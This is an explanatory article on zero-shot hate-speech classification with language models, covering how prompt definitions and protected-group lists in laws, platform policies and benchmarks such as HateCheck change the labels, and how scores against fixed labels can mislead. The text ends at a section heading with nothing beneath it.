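# Zero-shot hate-speech classification with language models: how the definition and the list of protected groups in the prompt change the labels

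## How a language model classifies hate speech without training examples

Hate-speech classification is the task of deciding whether a text abuses people because of who they are, such as their religion or a disability. Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and social scientists use them to estimate how much hate speech a platform carries. Until a few years ago, building a classifier meant collecting thousands of texts, paying people to label them and training a model on the result. Now a user can give a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a text and an instruction in ordinary language, and the model returns a label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when the prompt contains no labelled examples and the model has not been trained specifically for the task.

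A trained classifier learns what counts as "hate speech" from labelled examples, whereas a zero-shot classifier relies on a definition of a sentence or two in the prompt. If the prompt gives no definition, the model uses its default concept, the notion of hate speech it acquired in general training. The definition in the prompt is easy to rewrite, and rewriting it may change the labels.

### The parts of the prompt

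Every classification prompt needs a task question, a set of allowed labels, the text itself and an output format. Many prompts add a definition, and most definitions contain a group list, the part that names the protected groups or characteristics. Here is an invented prompt without a definition, with the name of each part on the left:

```
Task question    Is the text below hate speech?
Allowed labels   hateful, non-hateful
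Text             I live with two immigrants.
Output format    Answer with one label and nothing else.
```

The same prompt with a definition:

```
Task question    Is the text below hate speech?
Definition       Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group,
                 or at a person for belonging to one.
   Group list    Protected groups are those defined by race, religion,
                 sex, sexual orientation, disability or age.
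Allowed labels   hateful, non-hateful
Text             I live with two immigrants.
Output format    Answer with one label and nothing else.
```

The text here is harmless under any definition. A hostile sentence about immigrants would be harder to classify with the second prompt, because its list of groups includes neither national origin nor immigration status.

Real prompts often combine the definition with other instructions. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compared prompts with and without a definition on four datasets, but the longer prompt also explained what each label meant, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the definition and the explanations. The GPT-5.1 prompt in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) first casts the model as an expert, then defines hate speech, lists typical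 forms such as threats and dehumanisation, and adds a rule that merely offensive or political posts that target no identity group are non-hate.

Output formats range from a bare digit to a structured record with fixed fields. A model can fail to return any allowed label. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), Das, Pandey and Mukherjee asked an early ChatGPT model for a plain yes or no and got no usable answer for about 3.5% of their Arabic test cases. Temperature, a setting outside the prompt, can also affect the label because it controls how much chance enters the answer. Das and colleagues set it to 0, while Tonneau and colleagues used 1.0, at which the same prompt and text can produce different labels on different runs.

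### Hate speech, offensive language and abuse of an individual

A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as religion or disability, that a definition of hate speech uses as a basis for protection. A protected group is a set of people who share a protected characteristic. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or targets its members for belonging to it. Under this definition, a text is hate speech only if it is abusive and the abuse is based on a protected characteristic.

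Offensive language can be very crude and still fail the second test. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) made this distinction standard in the field with *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They gathered tweets containing words from a hate-speech lexicon and had at least three people label each one as hate speech, offensive only, or neither. A majority of a tweet's coders chose hate speech for just 5% of the tweets and offensive language for 76%. Much of the offensive material was everyday swearing or quoted rap lyrics.

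Röttger and colleagues count "You make me sick" as abusive but non-hateful, because nothing in it ties the abuse to a group. Adding the name of a protected group after "You" makes the sentence hateful, even if it still addresses one person. The label depends on the reason for the abuse, not on how many people it targets. "Artists are parasites to our society" is also non-hateful, because profession is not among the protected characteristics.

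Classifiers still make many of their mistakes at these borders. Given the labels hate, offensive and normal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of merely offensive posts as hate in one of the datasets that Paschalides and colleagues used. Tonneau and colleagues found that offensive posts with no protected target were the largest source of false positives among the tweets that older, purpose-trained classifiers scored as most hateful.

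### Measuring the errors

To score a classifier, one compares its output with reference labels, the labels that a benchmark counts as correct. Suppose 1,000 texts, of which 100 have the reference label "hateful", and these invented results:

| Reference label | Classifier: hateful | Classifier: non-hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-hateful | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts labeled correctly, here 890 of 1,000, or 89%. This is lower than the 90% that a program would reach by answering "non-hateful" every time.

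The false-negative rate is the share of hateful texts that the classifier labels non-hateful, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-hateful texts that it labels hateful, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of correct labels in the two classes, (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. The program that labels every text non-hateful has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

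F1 combines precision and recall for one class. Precision is the share of the classifier's "hateful" labels that are right, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier labels hateful, here 80%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.59 for the hateful class. The same calculation gives 0.94 for the non-hateful class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.76, and gives both classes equal weight whatever their size. Paschalides and colleagues chose it for this equal weighting because the share of hateful texts in their datasets ranges from 24% to 69%.

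Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. It equals (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the classifier's labels and the reference labels were independent. In the table, p<sub>o</sub> is 0.89. Since 10% of the reference labels and 17% of the classifier's labels are "hateful", p<sub>e</sub> is 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.764, and kappa is 0.53.

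One classifier scored 0.89, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.53 on the same texts. A researcher who used it to measure how common hate speech is would report 17% when the true figure is 10%.

Published results show similar gaps between overall and per-class scores. The best model of Davidson and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. *Respectful or Toxic?* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) reports a macro-F1 of about 53 (out of 100) for a model that labels nearly everything as hate. That score is the average of 94 for hateful texts and 12 for non-hateful ones.

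### HateCheck

Much of the evidence on definitions and group lists comes from a single English benchmark, HateCheck. Röttger and colleagues built it because overall scores on collected posts gave little idea of what a classifier was getting wrong. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They then listed 59 candidate abilities for a classifier and kept those for which they could write unambiguous cases, which ruled out humour, for example.

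The result is 3,728 short test cases in 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability. Eighteen tests contain 2,563 hateful cases, such as threats, slurs and hate with disguised spelling. The other eleven contain 1,165 non-hateful cases that resemble hate on the surface: reclaimed slurs, negated hate, abuse of objects or individuals, and counter-speech, in which someone quotes or mentions hate to oppose it.

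Most cases come from templates, which are sentences with a slot for a group name, such as the harmless "I live with two [IDENTITY]." and "[IDENTITY] are great." Seven groups fill the slot: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Only the group name changes, so a difference in the labels suggests that the name caused it. Röttger and colleagues tried this on a classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset. It correctly labelled 35% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups.

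Ten trained annotators checked the cases, with five reviewing each one. If fewer than four of the five agreed with a case's intended label, Röttger and colleagues removed the whole template. As a result, the reference labels are unusually reliable, but the texts are also unusually easy to judge compared with real posts. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. A later suite, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), applies the same design to ten other languages.

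### From entailment models to ChatGPT

The first zero-shot classifiers could not follow instructions. In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The premise was the post and the hypothesis was a hand-written sentence. The model labelled 79.4% of HateCheck correctly with the hypothesis "That contains hate speech." and 66.6% with the worst wording they tried. They then added a hypothesis for each of the seven groups, such as "This text is about Muslims.", and rejected the hate speech label if the model found that none of these held. These hypotheses in effect formed a list of protected groups. Adding them raised accuracy on abuse of individuals from 8% to 79% but lowered accuracy on hate expressed through slurs from 85% to 71%,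 presumably because a slur often stands in for the group's name. With three more strategies of this kind, overall accuracy reached 87.3%.

Models that take instructions arrived in the same period. As early as 2021, researchers had asked GPT-3 whether a text was racist or sexist. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had two openly available models label texts from eight datasets as "respectful" or "toxic", the word pair that had worked best in earlier trials, and scored the answers as hate-speech labels. The better model's macro-F1 ranged from 54 to 83 across the datasets. In 2023 ChatGPT became the usual subject. *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT answered "non-hateful" or "uncertain" for a sizable number of tweets that a dataset labels as implicit hate. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023) used separate yes-or-no questions for "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic", each with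 its own definition.

Das and colleagues gave the model a definition with a list of protected groups and tested it on HateCheck. They report a macro-F1 of 89.2 for English, the average of 99.7 for hateful cases and 78.6 for non-hateful ones. Those two figures are probably the percentages of each class that the model labeled correctly, which would make 89.2 a balanced accuracy. They cannot both be F1 scores, because on a suite of HateCheck's size, 99.7 for the hateful class allows only about 15 errors in total, which would put the non-hateful class above 99 too. Either way, the model found almost all the hateful cases but over-flagged non-hateful ones, especially counter-speech and abuse of individuals.

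### Accuracy in 2026

The strongest models now do well on HateCheck. The table shows the macro-F1 that Paschalides and colleagues measured for two OpenAI models when the prompt included the dataset's definition and a written rule for applying it.

| Dataset | Texts | Hateful | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Written test cases | 69% | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| Dynamic | Written to fool classifiers | 55% | 0.897 | 0.858 |
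| HateXplain | Posts from Twitter and Gab | 31% | 0.776 | 0.677 |
| MHS | Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | 24% | 0.682 | 0.691 |

The scores fall as the texts become more like ordinary posts. Model errors don't explain the whole drop, since a label can follow the definition in the prompt and still contradict the annotators. The high scores on HateCheck may also be inflated, because the test has been public for years and nobody outside the companies that built the models can say whether it was in the training data.

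Ordinary traffic is even harder to classify because hate speech is rare in it. In a sample representing one day of Twitter in 2022, Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only at very low precision. Because harmless tweets are so much more common, the invented classifier from the table of counts would flag about 9,970 of them in 100,000 such tweets, along with 232 of the 290 hateful ones. About 2% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful.

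Near-perfect overall accuracy can also hide a large change for one group. HateCheck has 325 hateful templates that it fills identically for all seven groups. Suppose a new wording of the definition makes a classifier miss 33 more of these sentences about disabled people. The false-negative rate for that group on those templates rises by ten percentage points, but accuracy over the whole suite falls by less than one. If the same wording corrects 33 errors elsewhere, overall accuracy does not change. Such offsetting changes occurred when Paschalides and colleagues added a definition to the prompt of a small open model. Almost one in five of its labels on the Dynamic texts changed, but macro-F1 moved by less than a point. Recent models also still treat groups unevenly. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on HateCheck, and all had a balanced accuracy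 above 0.95, but two of them missed hateful sentences about women markedly more often than the same sentences about other groups.

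## Choosing a definition and its list of protected groups

A classifier that does not flag a hostile sentence about immigrants is wrong only if its definition protects immigrants. Nobody has produced a definition that suits every use. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) argue that the choice of definition should depend on its purpose. A platform that wants to keep its users safe may need a broad definition, while a system that supports law enforcement should flag only what a court could punish.

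Khurana and colleagues break the choice of definition into five criteria: which groups can be targets, whether socially dominant groups count, whether it matters who is speaking, how the text has to refer to the group, and what potential consequences the text must have. Someone writing a definition can set each criterion strictly or loosely, or leave it open on purpose to see how annotators respond, but criteria are often left open by accident. None of the 20 English datasets they reviewed has a definition that mentions the speaker, and most do not specify how a text must refer to the group.

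### The choices inside a definition

The list of protected groups varies even between neighbouring countries. Belgian criminal law protects groups defined by language, but Dutch law does not. A study may also narrow the list to one characteristic, or add groups that people have historically disparaged where the classifier will be used.

Listing "sex" or "race" does not settle whether men or white people are protected. Khurana and colleagues call a group dominant if society's institutions generally favour it. They suggest that a definition can ignore attacks on dominant groups, treat them like any other attacks, or count only the worst, such as calls for violence. The argument for treating dominant groups differently is that hateful sentences do more damage to people who lack the power to answer back. The arguments against are that the law often makes no such distinction and that someone would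 have to decide which groups are dominant in each country. *DEFVERIFY*, by Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), gives "white men are trash" as an example of an attack on a dominant group. Of the six dataset definitions it examines, two exclude such attacks, two include them and two do not specify.

Most definitions, including HateCheck's, cover abuse of individuals as well as groups, provided the abuse is tied to group membership. The target need not actually belong to the group. For example, YouTube's *Hate speech policy* bans shouting at someone that a protected group are "pests", whether or not that person is a member. Some short dictionary definitions mention only hatred of a group, so it is unclear whether they cover attacks on individual members.

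A related choice is whether an attack on a belief counts as an attack on the believers. Dutch law protects members of a religion but permits many hostile statements about the religion itself. Khurana and colleagues think this distinction is sometimes hard to defend, and give the example of the hashtag #BanIslam, which names a religion but can clearly harm Muslims.

The kind of expression matters as much as the target. Incitement is at the severe end and means words likely to stir others to hatred or violence. A prosecutor need not show that anyone acted on them. Khurana and colleagues treat incitement to hatred and to violence as standard parts of a definition, and incitement to discrimination and insults to a group as optional ones. "Insult" can cover both a remark about women's taste in shoes and a claim that a minority are leeches, so a definition that includes insults needs to indicate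 how serious they must be.

Many rules make exceptions for people who quote hate speech to condemn it, members of a group who reclaim a slur, and satire. YouTube also allows educational and documentary material, but the context must appear in the video itself, not just in the title or description. Some exceptions depend on who the speaker is, information that a classifier usually lacks. In *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, Bunovska (2026) tested a definition that exempts slurs used by members of the targeted group, unless the speaker's membership is unknown. This exemption therefore never applies to anonymous text.

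*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) combines the answers into a definition for one task. The definition covers sexual orientation, excludes dominant groups and ignores who is speaking. The text must contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur, and it must either insult sexual minorities or incite violence, hate or discrimination.

### Taking existing definitions apart

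The five criteria help an author decide what to cover. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) started instead from existing definitions. They collected 20 from research, platforms, official documents and two chatbots, and sorted their contents into 14 conceptual elements in three layers.

| Layer | Elements |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Form of communication; target; problematic content; addressed attributes |
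| More detail on the foundations | Longer descriptions of the form, the target and the content; a list of the attributes |
| Accessory | Consequences for society; consequences for individuals; exceptions; implicit hate speech; examples; references to laws |

The fourth foundational element separates hate speech from offensive language in this scheme. This element is the link between the attack and an attribute that the target shares, or supposedly shares, with a group. The other ten elements are optional. Melis and colleagues wrote a fixed phrase for most of them so that they could add one element to a prompt without changing the rest of the wording.

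This makes their scheme handier for writing prompts, but it has gaps. By their own count, only three of the 14 elements overlap with the five criteria, and neither dominance nor the speaker is among the 14. Someone who relied on the elements alone could write a long definition and still not know how to label a sentence about men. The five criteria, however, have no separate place for exceptions such as counter-speech. It makes sense to decide the scope with the criteria and then draft the text with the elements.

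A third scheme is better suited to comparing many definitions. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) presents HateDefCon, a dataset of 493 definitions: 278 from online platforms, 116 from laws, 49 from Wikipedia, 29 from research papers and 21 from dictionaries. Three annotators marked the components of each definition, which are grouped under target, intent or purpose, and act or means. They matched wording rather than meaning, so "harmful" counts towards the component "harm", but "hurt" is a separate component.

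The most frequent characteristics are religion, race, ethnicity and nationality. Age and sex are less frequent. This overall ranking deserves some caution because more than half of the collection consists of policies from nine platform companies in many translations, so one company's list can count dozens of times. The separate rankings for each type of source are more informative. Gender and sexual orientation are among the five most frequent components in the research papers but not in the laws, where the top five include race and religion.

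Researchers often borrow their definitions of hate speech. Korre and colleagues found that 17 of 30 research papers took theirs from another paper, a law or a platform. One much-copied source is the legal scholar John Nockleby's entry in a 2000 encyclopedia of the American constitution. It defines hate speech as communication that disparages people on the basis of "some characteristic", gives seven examples and ends with "or other characteristic". Two datasets in Melis and colleagues' collection repeat this definition almost word for word, as does a dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets. One of the three covers only hate against women and immigrants, although the borrowed definition is far wider. Pasting the definition from such a dataset into a prompt gives the model a different task from the one the annotators did.

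### Closed lists, open lists and descriptions

Nockleby's "or other characteristic" makes the list open. A closed list covers only the characteristics it names. A definition can instead describe the kind of characteristic it covers, as the Measuring Hate Speech dataset does with "actual or perceived innate characteristics". A few definitions do neither. Davidson and colleagues, for instance, refer only to hatred towards "a targeted group", which could be any group.

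Of the 20 definitions that Melis and colleagues reprint, 11 have open lists (counting those that begin with "such as"), six have closed lists and three name no characteristic. All three platforms in the collection have closed lists, as does the European Union's code of conduct with technology companies. Only two of the 13 definitions from the research literature have closed lists, one of them HateCheck's. Organisations that have to enforce a rule evidently feel more need than most researchers to specify exactly which characteristics it covers.

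Melis and colleagues prefer a description to a list because they object to the term "protected group". Authors often use the term to separate hate speech from merely offensive language, but readers then need a definition of which groups are protected, and that definition varies with culture, law and people's sensitivities. Melis and colleagues regard it as circular to rest the definition of hate speech on this second definition. Their own base definition describes malevolent content that targets people because of "inherent characteristics" ascribed to their group and common to its members. An author may add a list, but the list should not determine what counts as hate speech.

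"Circular" is a little strong, because the definition depends on a law outside it, and a law that lists protected groups does not refer back to hate speech. The objection is a good one against a prompt that says "protected group" without listing the groups, since the model has to supply the list from its default concept. It is much weaker once the list is in the prompt. The list still depends on outside sources, usually laws, but readers can look up those sources and disagree with them. Röttger and colleagues cite British, American and European equality law for HateCheck's list, and YouTube attributes its own to existing laws and expert advice.

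The word "inherent" also needs interpretation. People convert to religions and leave them. Melis and colleagues' optional list includes social status and health conditions, both of which can change within a year. If those are inherent, it is hard to say why an occupation or a party membership is not. In zero-shot classification, a description of this kind leaves the borderline cases to the model.

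In criminal law, the argument for an explicit list is that people should be able to tell what the state will punish. Khurana and colleagues argue more generally that law has to separate punishable hate speech clearly from speech that freedom of expression protects. Legislators can still leave the list open, and EU countries differ on this. Bunovska reprints the Bulgarian provisions, which cover only race, nationality, ethnic origin and religion, and the Croatian one, which names about nine characteristics and then adds "any other characteristics".

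Anyone testing a classifier has a practical reason to specify the protected groups. *DEFVERIFY* compares a model's behavior with what its dataset's definition implies, and it sets no expectation for anything the definition leaves unmentioned. For example, it does not specify which groups a model trained on Davidson and colleagues' data should handle well. A zero-shot test has the same difficulty. If the definition does not settle whether veterans are protected, no label for a sentence about veterans can be called an error.

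Closed lists also have drawbacks, because they exclude groups that the author forgot and their terms still leave borderline cases. HateCheck's list includes national origin but not immigration status, yet immigrants are one of the seven groups in its test cases. A closed list is the easiest kind to score, especially if it settles such cases by naming the groups, such as immigrants. With an open list, the author should decide how to treat every doubtful group that occurs in the texts, and write those decisions down before seeing any output.

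### Lists in law and on platforms

The common legal minimum in the EU is the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008), which is still in force. It obliges member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against a group, or a member of one, defined by "race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin". The list is closed, and states may limit the offence to conduct that is either likely to disturb public order or threatening, abusive or insulting. The United Nations' Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech, launched in 2019, is a policy document and creates no offence. Its definition, as Melis and colleagues reprint it, is much wider. It covers pejorative or discriminatory language as well as attacks, and its list ends with "or other identity factor".

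The table compares these two lists with those of three platforms. "Open" means the list does not include the characteristic, but the general clause could cover it.

| Characteristic | EU Framework Decision (2008) | UN strategy (2019) | Meta (October 2026) | YouTube (July 2026) | Reddit (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ethnicity, religion, nationality or national origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
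| Sex or gender | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender identity | No | Open | Yes | Not named since 2025 | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | No | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | No | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No | Open | Only together with another characteristic | Yes | Open |
| Immigration status | No | Open | Only against the most severe attacks | Yes | Yes |
| General clause | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

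National law often goes beyond the EU minimum. By 2021, 20 of the 27 member states had criminalized incitement on grounds of sexual orientation, and 17 had done so for sex or gender. These European Commission figures are cited in Alexandersson's *Vill EU centralisera kampen mot näthat?* (2026), an article on a Swedish advocacy site. A prompt that refers to "EU law" on hate speech therefore needs to specify either the EU minimum or the law of a particular country.

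The European Commission wanted to add hate speech to the "EU crimes", the serious offences for which the EU can set common rules. This would have required a unanimous vote of the member states. In November 2025, the LGBTIQ+ Intergroup noted the lack of progress in *European Commission's second LGBTIQ Equality Strategy 2026-2030* (2025), and a year later the Commission withdrew the plan. The Commission is now considering a directive on online incitement to violence and hatred, as Alexandersson reported in *EU planerar direktiv mot näthat* (2026). It is not yet known which groups such a directive would protect.

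Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, rewrote its "hate speech" policy in January 2025 and renamed it "hateful conduct". Schneide (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, described the result as a significant broadening of the content allowed. Meta changed the banned forms of attack and the exceptions. The list of protected characteristics is the same before and after in the marked-up comparison published with Meta's *Hateful conduct*, so comparing only the lists would miss the change. The new text still bans contempt in general terms but no longer gives "I hate" and "I despise" as examples. It also permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. The Independent reported that Meta also removed a rule against calling protected groups "freaks" or "abnormal".

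The version of YouTube's list that Melis and colleagues reprint includes "gender identity and expression", while the current version has only "Sex, Gender, or Sexual Orientation". Tubefilter reported the change in *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules* (2025), along with the deletion of an example about calling a protected status a mental illness. Whether the list still protects trans people now depends on how broadly a reader, or a language model given the list, interprets "gender".

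Reddit's list of protected characteristics is open-ended, but the rule protects "marginalized or vulnerable groups". Bunovska and two other annotators took this to mean that the rule doesn't cover attacks on dominant groups such as men. The rule may therefore protect only some of the people who share a characteristic.

### Four statements under four definitions

Suppose someone posts four sentences that differ only in the group they name. The Harbour Party is fictional. The table shows the result of applying each definition as written, and a court or a moderator might decide differently.

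| Statement | EU Framework Decision | UN strategy | Meta | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants are dishonest. | Not hateful | Hateful, if immigration status is an "identity factor" | Not hateful | Hateful |
| Women are dishonest. | Not hateful | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| Men are dishonest. | Not hateful | Hateful | Hateful | Not hateful |
| Members of the Harbour Party are dishonest. | Not hateful | Unclear | Not hateful | Probably not hateful |

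No two columns match, and the reasons differ. None of the four sentences meets the Framework Decision's definition, because they contain insults but no incitement, so the list of protected groups has no effect. If the sentences called for hatred, the list would matter. The one about immigrants might qualify if a court took "immigrants" to mean people of foreign national origin, but the one about women would not.

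Meta's policy explicitly bans allegations of dishonesty as insults, but it puts them in the less severe of two tiers and protects immigrants only against the more severe one. It therefore wouldn't cover a sentence calling immigrants dishonest, but it would cover one comparing them to insects. "Some women are dishonest" would probably be allowed, since the policy exempts statements about less than half of a group. Reddit's rule treats the sentences about women and men differently, although both concern gender, which is on its list.

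The Harbour Party is the hardest case for the open lists. Political allegiance is part of many people's identity, so it could be an "other identity factor", but most readers would be surprised if everyday criticism of politicians counted as hate speech. The base definition of Melis and colleagues does not help much, because the answer depends on whether allegiance is inherent. Some definitions settle the question by listing political views explicitly. The definition for HASOC, a series of shared tasks on hate speech in English and Indian languages, includes political opinion, so under it the sentence about the Harbour Party would very likely be hateful.

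## Making the correct labels match the definition

The sentence "Women are dishonest" is hateful under the UN strategy's definition but not under the EU Framework Decision. A benchmark normally has only one reference label for each text, so anyone who tests several definitions against it will count some answers as errors even though they correctly follow the definition in the prompt.

Suppose a prompt contains a closed list of protected groups that leaves out women and disabled people. On HateCheck, a model that follows this list perfectly will label at least 650 sentences "non-hateful" when their reference label is "hateful" (325 about each group), so its accuracy cannot exceed 82.6%. A model that applies HateCheck's own definition instead of the list can still reach 100%.

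### What a score against fixed labels measures

If the reference labels stay the same while the definition changes, the scores show which definition brings the model's labels closest to the annotators'. This helps someone who wants to reproduce a dataset's labels, but it does not show how well the model follows instructions. Bunovska points out that Melis and colleagues, who tested many definitions in zero-shot prompts, do not mention relabelling their texts for each one. If they kept the original labels, a low score for a narrow definition may mean that the model followed it.

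The same ambiguity affects experiments with deliberately wrong definitions. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped the definitions of "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal" in prompts for the HateXplain dataset but left the dataset's labels unchanged. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. GPT-4's score fell from 0.42 with the correct definitions to an average of 0.27 with the swapped ones. The score could have dropped because GPT-4 followed the swapped definitions or because they confused it. With three equally common labels, a model that followed the swapped definitions as faithfully as the correct ones would score about zero, so GPT-4 probably kept mostly to the ordinary meaning of the labels. Rescoring the answers against reference labels swapped in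 the same way would have tested this directly.

A model's stated confidence does not indicate whether the definition in the prompt matches the dataset. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) paired a definition from one dataset with texts from another, such as a hate-speech definition with chat messages from a game. The mismatched definitions shifted the labels, but the models' stated confidence stayed about the same. The researchers also prompted each of nine models to explain the concept in its own words. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41). A good score against fixed labels may therefore partly reflect the model's default concept.

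One remedy is to keep the labels and choose a definition that matches them. Paschalides and colleagues did this by paraphrasing each dataset's own criteria in the prompt. For the Dynamic texts, the prompt specifies that the target must be a vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against group. This makes the comparison between model and annotators fairer, but it allows only one definition per dataset and assumes that the annotators followed their instructions, which they did not always do. In the Measuring Hate Speech data, whose definition covers attacks on men, Khurana and colleagues found that one comment calling men trash was labelled "hate" while two similar comments were not.

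### A prompt tuned to the ETHOS labels

If the labels are fixed, a program that rewrites the prompt to raise the score may change the definition, and a higher score will make the change look like an improvement.

This happened with ETHOS, a dataset of 998 YouTube and Reddit comments. Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues (2020) labelled the comments with the help of paid online annotators. Annotators who found hate speech in a comment chose one or more of six categories: gender, race, national origin, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The categories did not include political groups or any health condition other than disability.

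*ELPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used ETHOS to test a method that generates many prompts and keeps the best. The starting prompt asked "Is the following text hate speech?" without defining the term. GPT-4o wrote new versions, partly by analysing texts that earlier versions had mislabelled, and another model, Doubao-pro, labelled the texts. The final classifier combines the votes of three prompts. On 217 test texts, its F1 was 98.4 out of 100, compared with 93.0 for the starting prompt.

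All three prompts contain a definition and extend the group list to "mental or physical health status, or other identities". One also tells the model to include political and ideological groups. The addition of health probably came from the training data. Two of the prompts include the sentence "all mental illnesses are awful and must be treated" as an example with the label "hateful", although it disparages illnesses rather than the people who have them. GPT-4o seems to have generalized from this odd label.

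The 5.4-point gain corresponds to roughly a dozen texts. The published algorithm also fits the weights of the three votes to the test texts, which is bad practice but made little difference here, since equal weights gave 98.3. More importantly, the score does not show whether the classifier should protect political groups. If few of the 217 texts attack such groups, the wider list will barely lower the test score. On a forum full of political quarrels, the same prompt could raise the prevalence estimate considerably. The prompts' instruction to be careful in doubtful cases may offset some of this, but the researcher would still be measuring something other than what the ETHOS annotators labelled.

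A sensible precaution is to settle the definition and the group list before tuning and let the program edit only the rest of the prompt.

### Deriving the labels from the definition

Relabelling means giving the same texts new reference labels based on each definition. Annotators could reread every text under every definition, but that is slow, and their own views of hate speech may influence the labels. Bunovska instead derived the labels by rule.

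The first step is to break the definition into components. Bunovska used the five Hate Speech Criteria and recorded what the definition includes, excludes and leaves open for each component. Three people did this separately for each definition and then resolved their disagreements.

Next, each text needs tags for its target and type of attack. These tags describe only the text, so the same tags work with every definition. For example, "I hate women." has the target "gender", names the group directly and expresses hatred.

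A rule then combines the two. A text is hateful if it matches at least one item in every component that the definition specifies. The rule ignores components that the definition does not mention. The Bulgarian law lists religion but not gender, so "I hate women." does not match the law's target component and is non-hateful. If a definition excludes dominant groups, any attack on one is also non-hateful. The table applies the rule to four sentences.

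| Text | Target | Dominant group | Attack | Bulgarian law | Croatian law | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I hate Muslims. | Religion | No | Hatred | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| I hate women. | Gender | No | Hatred | Non-hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| Men are a pest. | Gender | Yes | Insult | Non-hateful | Hateful | Non-hateful |
| I never said that women are scum. | Gender | No | None | Non-hateful | Non-hateful | Non-hateful |

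The tags came from *DEFVERIFY*, for which Khurana and colleagues extended HateCheck. They tagged each text with its target, whether the target group is dominant, and whether the text refers to the group by name, stereotype or slur. Other tags mark insults to a group and incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination. They also added texts about men and white people, because all seven of HateCheck's original groups are non-dominant. If a definition excludes dominant groups, these texts can be used to check whether a classifier wrongly flags attacks on those groups. For definitions that separate offensive language from hate, Khurana and colleagues added 120 offensive texts, such as insults to individuals.

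They built the suite for classifiers trained on labelled data and deliberately did not test large language models, whose training data is often unknown. They found that classifiers trained on the Dynamic dataset flagged attacks on white people as hate, although the dataset's definition excludes white people as targets. Of the training texts containing the word "white", 746 were labelled "hate" and 394 were not. Many of these texts asserted white superiority, so the classifiers may have learned to treat the word itself as a sign of hate.

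Changing the labels to match the definition can also help in training. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on texts paired with contradictory policies, so that the same text violates one policy and is allowed under another. Memorising the text doesn't help, because the correct label depends on the policy.

### Groups that the definition does not mention

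The Bulgarian law leaves out gender but does not state that women are unprotected. Bunovska counts an unlisted group as excluded whenever the definition lists others, reasoning that a list implies a restriction. This is reasonable for a closed list in a criminal law, but an open list has a general clause that covers the unlisted groups too.

The assumption makes the task harder because the model has to infer that the list is complete. If it flags "I hate women." under the Bulgarian law, it may have ignored the definition or treated the listed grounds as examples. The answer counts as a false positive in both cases.

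*DEFVERIFY*, by contrast, sets no expected label for anything a definition leaves out. This avoids penalising a model for a gap in the definition, but it also removes the texts that could show whether the model treats unlisted groups as protected. A narrow definition would exclude many of the texts about unlisted groups from the test.

If the researcher controls the wording, it is better to add a sentence such as "No other groups are protected" and then score every text. If the definition comes from a law or a platform's policy, its wording has to stay as it is, but the researcher can calculate the scores twice, once treating unlisted groups as unprotected and once leaving out the texts about them. A large difference would show that the result depends heavily on the assumption that unlisted groups are unprotected.

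### Six definitions and two small models

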